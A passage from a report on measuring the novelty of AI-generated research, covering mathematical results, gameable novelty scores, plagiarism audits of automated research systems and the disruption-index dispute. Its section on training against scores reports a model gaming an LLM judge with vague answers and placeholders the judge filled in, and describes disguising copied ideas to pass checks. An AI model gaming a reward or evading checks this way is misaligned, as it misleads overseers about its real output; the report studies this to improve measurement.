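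| Unique Games Conjecture | Essentially autonomous | Landmark breakthrough | 1 or 2 |

Problem 728 and the Unique Games Conjecture have the same autonomy rating on Google's scale but are three levels apart in significance, which is why Tao's pattern from January no longer held in October. Even the Unique Games proof ranks near the bottom of the six-level scale, because a person had posed the question 24 years earlier. Google's scale doesn't take this into account.

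Autonomy is also the harder rating for outsiders to check. They can read a proof and judge its importance, but they usually have to rely on the developer's account of the prompts, failed attempts and human corrections. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI's release of a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 set off a heated dispute over how much of the work human mathematicians had done.

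### How much the record can support

The mathematical record has two advantages over expert ratings and similarity scores. When a result is judged "already known", the entry names the earlier work, so anyone can check that work and correct the entry. Each entry is also dated, so a forecaster can reconstruct what people believed on a given day and test whether novelty rose before research automation did.

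Corrections take time, and nearly all of them change a result from "new" to "already known", so the latest results look better than they will later. Suppose AI systems announce 30 solutions as new every quarter, and searchers eventually find ten of each 30 in print, five within three months and the rest within a year. A chart drawn today would show 20 new solutions for each quarter more than a year old, about 25 for the last full quarter, and a rate of 30 a quarter for results announced this week. It would slope upwards even though the true rate had not changed. Counting each result by its status a fixed time after its announcement, such as one year, would remove this slope, as long as people searched equally hard each year.

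The record also can't show what share of open mathematical problems AI can solve, because nobody chose the problems at random. Bloom's list reflects one mathematician's interests, and the early successes came mainly from problems that others had neglected. Suppose 40 of 700 open problems would take the right specialist an afternoon. A system that solved ten of those and nothing else would have a success rate of 1.4%, which would reveal little about its chances on the other 660. Even a success rate can't be calculated from the October release, which lists 372 successes but not the number of problems OpenAI's model attempted.

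A failed search also doesn't prove that no earlier solution exists. It is stronger evidence when more people would have recognised one. For an obscure Erdős problem, it may be very weak evidence. AI-assisted solutions to problems 281, 333 and 1026 were all announced as new and then turned out to be redundant. An overlooked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is very unlikely, because a whole research community had followed every advance since 2002. For famous problems, the doubt is whether the method is new, since it may contain old ideas in an unfamiliar form. Settling that requires experts who can understand the proof, and in October 2026 the proofs arrived much faster than experts could read them.

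## How novelty measures can be gamed

A novelty score can rise without any increase in novelty, whether or not anyone intends it. An author may manipulate a score deliberately. A developer may train an AI system on a score, or keep only its highest-scoring outputs, and so favour work that the measure overrates. A system may also copy existing work undetected because its novelty check misses the source. All three inflate a forecaster's data, but they need different remedies, since rules against misconduct may deter an author but won't improve a search tool that misses sources.

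### Cheap ways to raise a score

Citation measures are easy to manipulate because authors choose their own references. Uzzi's and Lee's scores, for example, use the 10th percentile of a paper's journal pairs. If a paper has 30 references from journals that are often cited together, adding one irrelevant reference from a remote field creates 30 unusual pairs, about 6% of the new total of 465. Adding a second brings the unusual pairs to about 60 out of 496, or 12%, so the 10th percentile is now an unusual pair and the paper looks novel.

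Some measures count a new journal pair or a new word only after another paper reuses it. This screens out accidents, but an author can meet the requirement by reusing it in a second paper of their own. Giving known methods new names raises counts of new words, and rewording a whole paper can increase its distance from its source. A patent applicant can make a claim legally new by adding a trivial detail, such as stripes on a plant pot.

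Mass publication works even against a good novelty check. If a check catches 97% of known ideas, someone who submits 10,000 known ideas will still get about 300 accepted as new.

Authors can also tailor their writing to an LLM judge. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote research ideas as short plans with a purpose and a mechanism, without changing their content. On a set that included AI-written ideas, GPT-5.4's score for separating novel ideas from less novel ones fell from 70.5 to 62.4 out of 100 after the rewriting, while Claude Opus 4.6's hardly changed. A developer could therefore try several formats and keep the one a particular judge rates highest. Some judges may favour machine-written ideas even when nobody has tailored them to the judge, as in the "novelty mirage" that Sinhahajari and colleagues describe.

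### Copying that nobody intended

Most reviewers who rate a document's novelty don't search for earlier work it may have copied. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to search for it. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals from the system in Si and colleagues' 2024 experiment, four were examples that Si's group had published, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's automated research system.

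The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5. The authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%), and counting cases where nobody could be reached raises the total to 18 (36%). Five of the 12 were among the 14 examples the systems' developers had showcased. One proposal described a "resonance graph" that corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" in an existing paper. The reviewers in the 2024 experiment missed the match, probably because nobody had asked them to look for one.

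Telling experts to expect plagiarism may lead them to see too much of it. In four cases, the source papers' authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more, though the 24% figure already accounts for this. The study also included no human proposals, so it can't show whether people copy less. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources.

The documents that scored 5 had all passed an automatic plagiarism check, which removed only about 1% of proposals in Si's system. Copies that pass such a check may be harder than average for later readers to recognise, because the check has already removed the ones it could trace.

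To see why checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o turn 480 papers into disguised proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 88.8% of the copies when given the source paper, but only 51.3% when it had to search for the source. GPT-4o's rate fell from 89.0% to 68.5%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, detected none of the 36 copies they received. Finding the source was therefore harder than recognising it. The test included no original proposals, so it did not measure how often original work would be wrongly flagged.

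Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, gave the AI Scientist two ideas for making recommendation software more energy-efficient, and it generated ten more. It labelled all 12 novel, but at least four were known techniques, including micro-batching, which splits training data into small groups. The system searches a database of papers up to ten times, reading at most ten results per search. Beel and colleagues blame the errors on keyword matching, but this can't fully explain them, because one of the supplied ideas was "e-fold cross-validation" and the database contained papers that used exactly this term. The test covered one narrow topic and used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

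### The disguised-paper audit

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published an audit that measured both catch rates and false-alarm rates. They started with 100 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML had selected as spotlights and could use 95 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each as a proposal in four ways, making 380 disguises:

1. Change the voice from "we did" to "we propose".
2. Paraphrase the whole text, sharing no phrase longer than four words with the original.
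3. Give it a different motivation, reorder the contributions and drop the method's name.
4. Start from a different theoretical or practical problem and replace exact figures with general statements, so that a hurried reader would think the work unrelated.

Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge in every check that used one. The original papers all appeared after March 2026, and the judge's training data ended in January, so it couldn't recognise them from its training.

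To measure false alarms, Liu and colleagues needed ideas that were new at the cut-off date. Sonnet 4.6 wrote 3,000 ideas inspired by 30 papers from 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 compared each idea's contributions with papers from before and after the cut-off. An idea counted as "later realised" if a later paper established at least one of its contributions and no earlier paper in the pool had established any of them. The audit used 400 later-realised ideas.

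The table covers checks from six automated research systems, plus ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' claim-by-claim check. ARC's check is a lexical filter that compares keywords and titles without a language model.

| Check | Disguises rejected, original in pool (of 380) | Disguises rejected, original removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
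| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

ARC's filter caught most of the disguised copies that changed only the voice, and none of the others. Si and colleagues' check caught every disguised copy, but it also rejected nearly every idea that researchers later published. ResearchAgent's check rejected a larger share of these later-published ideas than of the copies.

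Any novelty check must limit how much a new idea may resemble an old one. A strict limit catches more copies but also rejects new work that builds on earlier papers, as most research does. Liu and colleagues showed this by changing only ClaimNov's final rule, so that it rejected a proposal if any single paper appeared to establish the proposal's central claim. ClaimNov then caught all 380 disguises, but its false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 56.8%.

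A good check should reject a disguise because it finds the original paper, so removing that paper should change its verdict to "novel". When the source was available, Si and colleagues' check named it correctly for 379 of the 380 disguises, so its search worked. But with the source removed, the check still rejected 359 of them because of some merely related paper.

ClaimNov's figures also look better than they should. Its advantage over CoI-Agent's check could be due to chance, since 14 of CoI-Agent's 15 false alarms came from ideas based on a single paper. Some of the later-realised ideas may not have been new. Annotators reviewed 45 of them and found that 17 were already in the pool, and ClaimNov had rejected none of those.

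ClaimNov was much worse at catching copies that nobody had planted. Another model had matched 837 of the 3,000 generated ideas to existing papers. Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov on 407 of these ideas, and it rejected only 18%. A version that read the nearest abstracts instead of the claim comparisons rejected 55%. The other model's matches were unreliable, but among nine duplicates that annotators confirmed, ClaimNov caught one and the abstract-reading version caught seven. ClaimNov's false-alarm rate therefore seems to be low partly because it is lenient.

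ClaimNov did worse with larger pools too, catching 28 of 40 level-four disguises when each pool held about 200 papers, down from 35 when each held 20. A real check must also find the source among millions of papers. If Gupta and Pruthi's models judged papers equally well in both settings, their searches found the source about 58% of the time with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o. At those rates, a check with ClaimNov's 97% catch rate would catch only about 56% to 75% of copies overall.

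Two of the checks erred in the opposite direction in earlier studies. Si's check removed about 1% of proposals, and the AI Scientist's rated all 12 of Beel's ideas novel. The judge model, the search and the ideas all differed between studies, so the cause is unclear. But changing the judge or the search could cause a similar swing in a forecaster's series.

### What later systems changed

The second version of the AI Scientist has no separate novelty check. Its model searches the literature while revising its ideas, and a person chooses which idea to run. When CoI-Agent rejects an idea as too similar to an existing paper, it identifies that paper to the generator and prompts it for another idea. Google's AI co-scientist discards ideas that seem known at a first review, then compares the rest with the literature.

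Newer judges also have more specific instructions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the judge has web search and must look for earlier work that undercuts an idea before giving it a high score. It must name the papers it compared the idea with and score only the core training mechanism, ignoring complexity and standard components. The judge in *NanoResearch* (2026) names the closest method among the references it receives and penalises trivial changes, such as adjusting a model's settings.

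These instructions address some simple tricks, such as adding parts to make a known method look more elaborate. But naming the closest reference does not help if the real source isn't on the list. Sternlicht and colleagues found that retrieving related papers and giving judges more time to reason helped little, and that their cheapest judge with an ordinary prompt beat two systems built specifically to assess novelty.

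### Selecting or training a system on a score

Selecting the highest-scoring output exaggerates its novelty even if the system has no access to the measure. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.17 with real novelty, the same as the correlation between reference distance and researchers' ratings, and that scores and real novelty both follow a bell curve. If a developer generates 200 ideas and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.7 standard deviations above average. The idea's real novelty will be only about 0.5 standard deviations above average (0.17 × 2.7), so most of the apparent gain is error.

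Training a system to score well on a measure can cause larger errors, because the system may learn to write text unlike any used to validate the measure. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose solutions to research questions. An LLM judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a paper that had answered the same question, and gave a reward of 1 if the core methods matched and 0 otherwise.

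The model earned rewards without better ideas in several ways, including writing at excessive length and staying vague. Sometimes it wrote only a placeholder such as "... the answer part ...". The judge, which could see the real abstract, then filled in the missing idea itself, compared it with the abstract and rewarded the model.

Salimi and colleagues replaced the single judge with two models that debate each proposal and a third that decides. On 177 proposals labelled by experts, the share of rewards that were deserved rose from 85% to 100%. But they had used the same proposals to choose between versions of the judge, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect new ways of gaming the reward. Experts rated the trained model's ideas as more novel than those of competing systems, but the model was rewarded for matching a real paper, so this isn't evidence that training on a novelty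 score works.

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) rewards novelty directly. Its training method calculates the average similarity between an idea's embedding and those of papers found by an online search, converts this to an innovation score from 0 to 10, and gives the novelty reward only if the score is above 5. An irrelevant idea could earn the reward, and so could a copy whose source the search missed. But the reward is the same for any score above 5, so it doesn't encourage the model to move further from the literature beyond that point. *DeepInnovator* (2026) separates the score from the suggestions for improvement to discourage the model from exploiting the judge's preferences.

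*SciMON* (2023) has a language model compare its ideas with earlier work and rewrite them until they are less similar. The ideas still tended to be incremental. Someone could disguise a copied idea in much the same way, so a lower similarity score could mean either that the idea has improved or that the copying is better hidden.

Even outputs that people find more original may be less useful. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusted a model's weights to favour novel answers on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Raters found the answers more original but less useful. A measure that combined originality, surprise and usefulness rose by 15%, which could be due to chance. The test isn't research, but the result suggests why a novelty score shouldn't be the only target.

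Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, select ideas by testing them instead. Their system hides part of the task description from the model that generates ideas, so that model is less likely to settle on familiar approaches. A second model, trained on the test results of 40,733 earlier proposals, then selects which new ones to run. It could discard half of the new proposals while keeping 82% of those in the top 5% by performance.

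The study's originality score measures how rarely a model proposes an idea, not whether the idea appears in prior work. If *g* of a model's *n* proposals express the same idea, its originality is 1 − log *g* / log *n*. Among 112 proposals, an idea that appears once scores 1 and an idea that appears four times scores 0.71. An old method from another field could therefore get a perfect score. Xu and colleagues state this limitation, but a forecaster who saw only the word "originality" could easily misread the result.

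None of these experiments shows that raising a novelty score makes ideas more novel relative to prior work. To test this directly, researchers could train a system on such a score and have experts search, as Gupta and Pruthi's did, for the sources of ideas it generated before and after training.

### Defences and their limits

One defence is to hide the reference pool so that developers can't adjust their systems to particular documents. But most prior art is public, and a system can still learn from the verdicts. If a generator makes four independent attempts to pass off a known idea as new, and each has a 97% chance of being caught, as with ClaimNov, at least one will succeed about 11% of the time. The risk may be higher if each rejection names the paper to avoid. Liu and colleagues tried this kind of feedback loop with 40 ideas per check, but that was too few to compare the results.

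Claim-level attribution makes it harder to rely on a vague score, because the check must identify which earlier paper contains which claim. *NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) also requires quotations from both the new paper and the earlier one, and verifies that each quotation appears in the stored text. If one doesn't, the system can't use it as decisive evidence against novelty. A real quotation may still be irrelevant. The system also examines at most two contributions per paper, and because it searches only titles and abstracts, it can miss a method described only in the body of an earlier paper.

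More evidence doesn't guarantee a better judgment of novelty. Tian and Liang tested their system on 50 papers, ten at each of five novelty levels. Its average error was 1.26 levels with one model and 1.16 with another, while answering "3" every time would have given an average error of 1.2. Schopf and Färber, who built the benchmark behind this test, found in *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) that models gave reasons closely resembling reviewers' but often gave different scores. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that model judges tend to give middling scores. Its partial remedy requires reading the model's internal states, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

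A judge can't simply remember the papers it is tested on if they were published after its training data ends. But newer judges need newer papers, so Liu and colleagues would need to rebuild their test for judges trained after March 2026. A system with web access could copy a paper published the day before, so its result needs to be compared with everything published up to the day it was produced, rather than only up to the end of the system's training data.

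Expert spot checks can catch errors that automatic judges share. Sternlicht and colleagues had a computer science professor review 30 pairs of ideas, each with one human and one AI idea. They chose 25 of the pairs because their best automatic judge had got them wrong. Without knowing which ideas were human, the professor preferred the human idea in every pair and considered none of the AI ideas novel. The review took about five hours.

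Spot checks should use a random sample, not examples the developer has chosen, and the experts should search for sources rather than just rate novelty. Even then, a small sample can miss many copies. If experts find no copies among 50 papers, the true share of copies could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. For a system that writes 10,000 papers a year, that would be almost 600 copies, plus any whose sources the experts failed to find.

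## Trends in measured novelty over time

The average of a novelty measure can drift for years for reasons unrelated to the research, even when nobody is gaming the measure. Databases become more complete, authors cite more papers, and search tools improve. The best-studied example is a trend in the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing its references. Researchers have argued about this trend for more than three years. The index is a poor measure of novelty, but the same problems could affect a time series on AI output.

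### The reported fall in disruption

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that both had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. Their findings came up in congressional hearings and speeches by White House officials, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*.

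Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the fall in measured disruptiveness mainly to papers and patents that seem to cite nothing. A paper with no references listed in the database scores 1, the maximum, as soon as anyone cites it, because no later paper can share its references. About 972,000 of the 22.5 million papers in the main dataset scored 1. A bug in the plotting software left them out of the published histograms, but they still counted towards the yearly averages.

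A small group like this can largely determine the average because most other scores are close to zero. If 10% of one year's papers score 1 and the rest average 0.01, the average is 0.109. If better record-keeping later cuts the first group to 2%, the average drops to about 0.03, although no paper has become less disruptive.

Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for a random sample of entries that scored 1 and had no recorded references. They found references in 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents. When they removed every work that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They concluded that the well-known downward trend is mostly a result of improvements in the databases.

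Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, attribute the decline in measured disruption to longer reference lists. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. When a paper has more references, more later papers cite those references without citing the paper itself, which pushes its index towards zero. Because the average index started above zero, this shift looks like a decline in disruption.

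Petersen and colleagues tested the idea on simulated citation networks, in which the number of papers and the length of their reference lists grew at realistic rates but nobody became less innovative. The disruption index fell about as much as it had in the real data. When they stopped the reference lists from growing, the index began to rise. They also compared articles in the journal *PNAS* with longer, online-only ones that went through the same review. The longer articles had 39% more references but similar team sizes and citation counts. Their scores were slightly closer to zero, and in a statistical model the references accounted for the whole difference. A companion paper, *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), calls the index unsuitable for comparisons across time.

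### The authors' answer and the state of the dispute

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that their critics had used poor data. Holst's group had relied partly on SciSciNet, a free database, because Web of Science, which the 2023 study used, isn't openly available. Park and colleagues matched the SciSciNet sample to better records and found that 20% of the matched works were not research. These included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which have no references for a database to omit. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references for 45 of them.

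This greatly weakens the 93% figure as evidence against the 2023 study. It doesn't explain why the fall nearly vanished when the critics removed the top-scoring papers from the Web of Science data. But that test was crude, because it also removed any papers that scored 1 despite having real references.

A better test keeps all the papers and adjusts for those without references. Park and colleagues ran the critics' statistical model on the Web of Science data and found that the index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They note that this is about the difference between the scores of an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). This comparison may overstate the fall's importance, since about a fifth of Nobel papers score below zero.

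They also calculated a version of the index without the term that Petersen's group blames for the decline, which counts later papers that cite a paper's references but not the paper itself. This version fell in the real citation network but stayed flat in randomly shuffled ones, so longer reference lists can't easily explain all of the decline. Petersen and colleagues object that even this version falls if authors cite themselves more, or if web links make it easier to cite a paper together with its sources. Either would be a real change in citing habits, but it wouldn't make the research less innovative.

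Petersen and colleagues analyzed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found almost no trend in the index after adjusting for reference lists, citations and team size. It rose by 0.06 standard deviations after 2008. Their data don't cover most of the fall that Park's group reported, which happened before 1990.

*Nature* published the critics' comment and the authors' reply together on 12 August 2026. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where several of the critics work, says that almost the entire decline disappears once they correct the errors, though Vincent Ginis, who led the research, adds that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, says the decline remains large. The title of the published comment says only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, a weaker claim than in the 2024 version. The Economist concluded that the question remains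 open.

Park's group also points to the number of studies that agree with it. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote, lists 105 studies of trends in disruption, most of which report a decline. Many of them apply similar formulas to overlapping databases, so they could share the same errors. Studies that don't use citations are more useful. One text analysis, for example, found that the disruptive potential of US patents had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Other studies on the list cover car models, Brazilian dance music or Japanese woodblock prints, which are only distantly related to science. The listed results for AI are mixed, with disruption rising in research papers after 2014 but falling in patents over roughly the two decades to 2020.

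Faulty records probably caused part of the reported fall, and nobody has shown how much of the rest reflects a change in research. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that this technical dispute distracts from a more basic problem, which is that "disruption" is a vague term. The delay should also worry forecasters, because the critics first submitted their comment in 2023, and anyone who waited for *Nature* to publish a correction would have relied on the original curve for about three years.

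### Research that uses AI

Several large studies compare papers whose human authors used AI with papers whose authors apparently didn't. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model classified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI, including older machine-learning methods, based on their titles and abstracts.

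Hao and colleagues turned the papers into embeddings and measured how wide an area each batch covered. Batches of AI papers typically covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Studies that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than studies that cited the same non-AI paper. Individual scientists seemed to benefit, since those who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't. Hao's group suggests that AI draws researchers towards popular problems with plenty of data.

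The 4.63% is a difference in breadth between two groups of papers, not a narrowing of science over time. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed the whole literature by that much. They also share terms such as "neural network", which may place them closer together in embedding space even if their subjects are just as varied. Nor does breadth measure novelty, since a hundred papers on one protein could all contain new results.

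*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) instead scored 1.1 million individual papers from 2004 to 2024. Of the papers that used AI, 21.8% counted as highly novel for the combinations of journals they cited, compared with 9.6% of the others. For new phrases, the AI papers were slightly behind, at 20.6% against 22.4%, but they were five percentage points ahead after adjustment for field, year and other differences.

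Ding and colleagues warn that the result for journals may largely come from how the score is calculated. A biologist who applies image-recognition software to cells has to cite both biology and computer science, so the paper gets a high score whether or not it finds anything new. As AI spreads through science, the average score could rise for this reason alone.

Bao and colleagues analysed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They represented each field's papers from a given year as a circle in embedding space, centred on the papers' average position and with a radius equal to their average distance from that centre. Medicine's centre moved further from its 2010 position than social science's did. Medicine's radius grew and then shrank, which the group links to the use of language models.

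They also looked for null claims, statements in an abstract that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. The share of papers without null claims had been falling for years, but it rose in both fields after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It rose more in medicine, where AI use was higher. This fits the group's survey experiment, in which every language model proposed null hypotheses less often than scientists did.

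### What these studies can attribute to AI

In all three studies, researchers chose for themselves whether to use AI. Those who did may have had more money, more data or different interests, so their papers might have differed even without AI. Hao and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

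Bao and colleagues write that AI use "drives" the movement of medicine's centre, but their evidence comes from comparing years and comparing two fields. Medicine had also just gone through a pandemic, which could have moved its centre and changed its radius. The timing of the change in null claims points more strongly to AI use. But if researchers began using chatbots to polish their abstracts, null results might have disappeared from the abstracts while staying in the papers.

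Another problem is that Bao's group detected AI use with the same tool as Hao's, which checks only titles and abstracts. It misses scientists who get ideas from a chatbot and don't mention it there, the kind of use that matters most for research automation. As such use spreads, the supposedly AI-free comparison group will include more papers that relied on AI, and any real effect of AI will look smaller.

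Randomly giving AI to some researchers would avoid the problem of self-selection. Toner-Rodgers (2024) claimed to report such an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. According to the paper, a large US company introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in randomly ordered waves, and scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, with more unusual structures, and filed patents with more new technical terms. But in May 2025, after an internal review, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the data or in the veracity of the research. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom the paper had thanked, said that nobody should rely on its findings. The numbers are therefore not evidence for forecasts, even where later work repeats them.

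### Three artefacts in a series on AI output

A forecaster could avoid having to decide which human papers used AI by tracking only what AI systems produce. Three other artefacts could still create a false trend or hide a real change in the systems.

AI systems now add to the prior art against which people judge their later results, so a system's measured novelty can fall even when its ability stays the same. Suppose a system can find 1,000 results in some field, and each year it publishes 200 of them chosen at random. In the first year, all 200 are new. In the second, about 40 repeat the first year's results, so about 80% are new, and in the third, about 64% are. These measurements are correct, because the repeated results are in the prior art, but a forecaster would be wrong to read the fall as a loss of ability.

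**Selective publication.** Outsiders see only the results that someone chose to publish. If novelty scores follow a bell curve and a company publishes the ten highest-scoring of 100 results, those ten will average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean of the full set. If the company generates 1,000 results the next year and again publishes the top ten, they will average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The published work will look much more novel because the company made more attempts. Journals also select what they publish, and Ding and colleagues note that their results partly reflect the preferences of reviewers and editors.

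Measured novelty can fall over time because better search finds more prior art. Suppose 60% of an AI system's results already exist in prior work. If the search finds 80% of those, it identifies 48% of all results as known, and the other 52% look new. If a better search finds 95%, it identifies 57% as known, and only 43% look new. The measured share of new results falls by nine points, although the AI hasn't changed and the true share is still 40%.

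The last row of the table shows the opposite danger, in which better search hides real progress.

| | Already in the prior art | Catch rate of the search | Look new | Really new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 80% | 52% | 40% |
| Better search, same AI | 60% | 95% | 43% | 40% |
| Better search, better AI | 50% | 95% | 52.5% | 50% |

Between the first and last rows, the true share of new results rises by ten percentage points, but the measured share barely changes. The search can also improve without new software because more people look for longer, as they did with the Erdős problems.

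A forecaster who knows the catch rate can correct for it. If there are no false alarms, dividing the share of results identified as known by the catch rate gives the share already in the prior art, so 48%/0.80 and 57%/0.95 both give 60%. Testers can estimate the catch rate by planting disguised copies of known papers, but ClaimNov caught far more of those than of the apparent duplicates that nobody had planted. A correction based on planted copies could therefore leave most of the error in place.

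### What a trustworthy series would hold fixed

To remove the effect of selection, the forecaster needs everything a system produced, including the failures, or at least a random sample of it. Each system should get the same kind of questions and the same number of attempts. Most developers don't publish enough for this, so the forecaster would probably have to run the systems.

The rule for choosing the reference pool should also stay the same. One sensible rule is to include everything public up to the day before each result. A second score could use a pool that ends before any system in the series produced anything. If a later system does worse on the first score but not on the second, growth in the prior art probably explains the difference. The second score can't replace the first, because as its pool ages, changes in vocabulary alone can raise scores.

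The search tool and any LLM judge will eventually need replacing, and the forecaster should then rescore the old results with the new tools, using only documents from before each result's date. In the example above, rescoring with the new search would lower the old results from 52% to 43%, so the forecaster would know that the upgrade accounted for the whole drop. Rescoring requires storing the old outputs and dated copies of the literature, and using judge models that nobody can silently update.

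Every round should also include planted copies and some results known to be new, to check whether the catch rate and the false-alarm rate have changed. Liu and Zhai point out that such controlled tests can be run on any new measure at any time, whereas human ratings go out of date and eventually have to be collected again. Scoring human papers from the same years in the same way would provide a further check. If their scores rise as much as the AI scores, the database or the measure is a more likely cause than a change in the AI.

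The questions can't stay the same for long, because once someone publishes the answers, as OpenAI did for many of the FrontierMath Erdős problems, later systems may learn them in training. The forecaster would have to keep drawing new questions by the same rule and test at least one system on both the old and new sets before its training data includes answers to either. Otherwise a change in difficulty could be mistaken for a change in the AI.

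## Whether measured novelty predicts the automation of research

Even a perfectly accurate record of how novel AI output has become would help forecasters only if novelty changed before research automation did. Whether novelty changes first depends on which event they want to forecast.

Forecasters use several targets, usually for research on AI itself. One is the share of research tasks that AI performs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that planners rethink long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Another target is how much AI speeds up research. The strictest target is AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, which the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, calls a Superhuman AI Researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead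 and colleagues (2026) consider this target met roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

AI could reach one of these targets long before another. Suppose coding and running experiments take 40% of a project's time, and AI cuts that to almost nothing. If progress depended only on people's time, research would go about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6), even though people still supplied every idea. A forecaster could ignore novelty when predicting this speed-up, but not when predicting the replacement of researchers, because companies employ the best ones partly for their ideas.

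### The case that novelty comes first

In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models had memorised nearly every known fact but had not, as far as he knew, "made a single new discovery". In a similar debate on the forum LessWrong, Cole Wyeth had argued that language models had never done anything important and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in science. He called this a crux, meaning that his wider view of the models depended on it. He thought they could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods but could not do novel research. If he was right, the first real insight would be an important warning.

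The AI safety researcher Abram Demski responded by asking for counterexamples in *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* (2025). He thought such insights were plausible because a model trained to predict text may combine scattered facts into a picture of the world that no single document contains. In one experiment he cited, researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. Demski conceded that the test was artificial, since people already knew the answer.

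Commenters disputed almost every example. Google's FunSearch had found a record-sized set of points in an eight-dimensional puzzle, but only by having a language model write millions of programs. Google's AI co-scientist had proposed a hypothesis that a team had already confirmed in unpublished work, but it had also proposed four others, and the team had apparently given it a related earlier paper. One commenter worried instead that people who take all the credit for insights they reach with a model's help will be surprised when models suddenly seem able to have insights alone. Recording the model's partial contributions would give them earlier notice.

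Wyeth did give one clear standard, that a proof of any open mathematical conjecture would count unless someone had constructed the conjecture for the purpose. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 surely meets it. By August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) treated Patel's observation as a fact about the previous year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that models changed because developers began training them on tasks with checkable outcomes as well as on human writing. RAND's 2025 commentary had predicted that AI's part in discoveries would remain ambiguous for several years, but in mathematics the prediction held for about a year.

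These results are evidence against the claim that language models can't produce anything new. Forecasters who track novelty rely on a different claim, that producing new ideas will be the last part of research to be automated, and these results don't show that.

### The case that novelty comes late or doesn't matter

AI took over much of the coding before it produced important new results. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) report that AI was generating half of Google's new code by early 2026, and quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. The AI Futures Project expects the same order. Its forecasts include an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

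Research can also speed up through many small improvements. METR's note cites a Google system, AlphaEvolve, that found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%. Sixty-nine successive cuts of that size would halve the training time. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had run the training of a helper model and improved the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%. A novelty measure might give such changes low scores, because many of them apply known techniques to new software.

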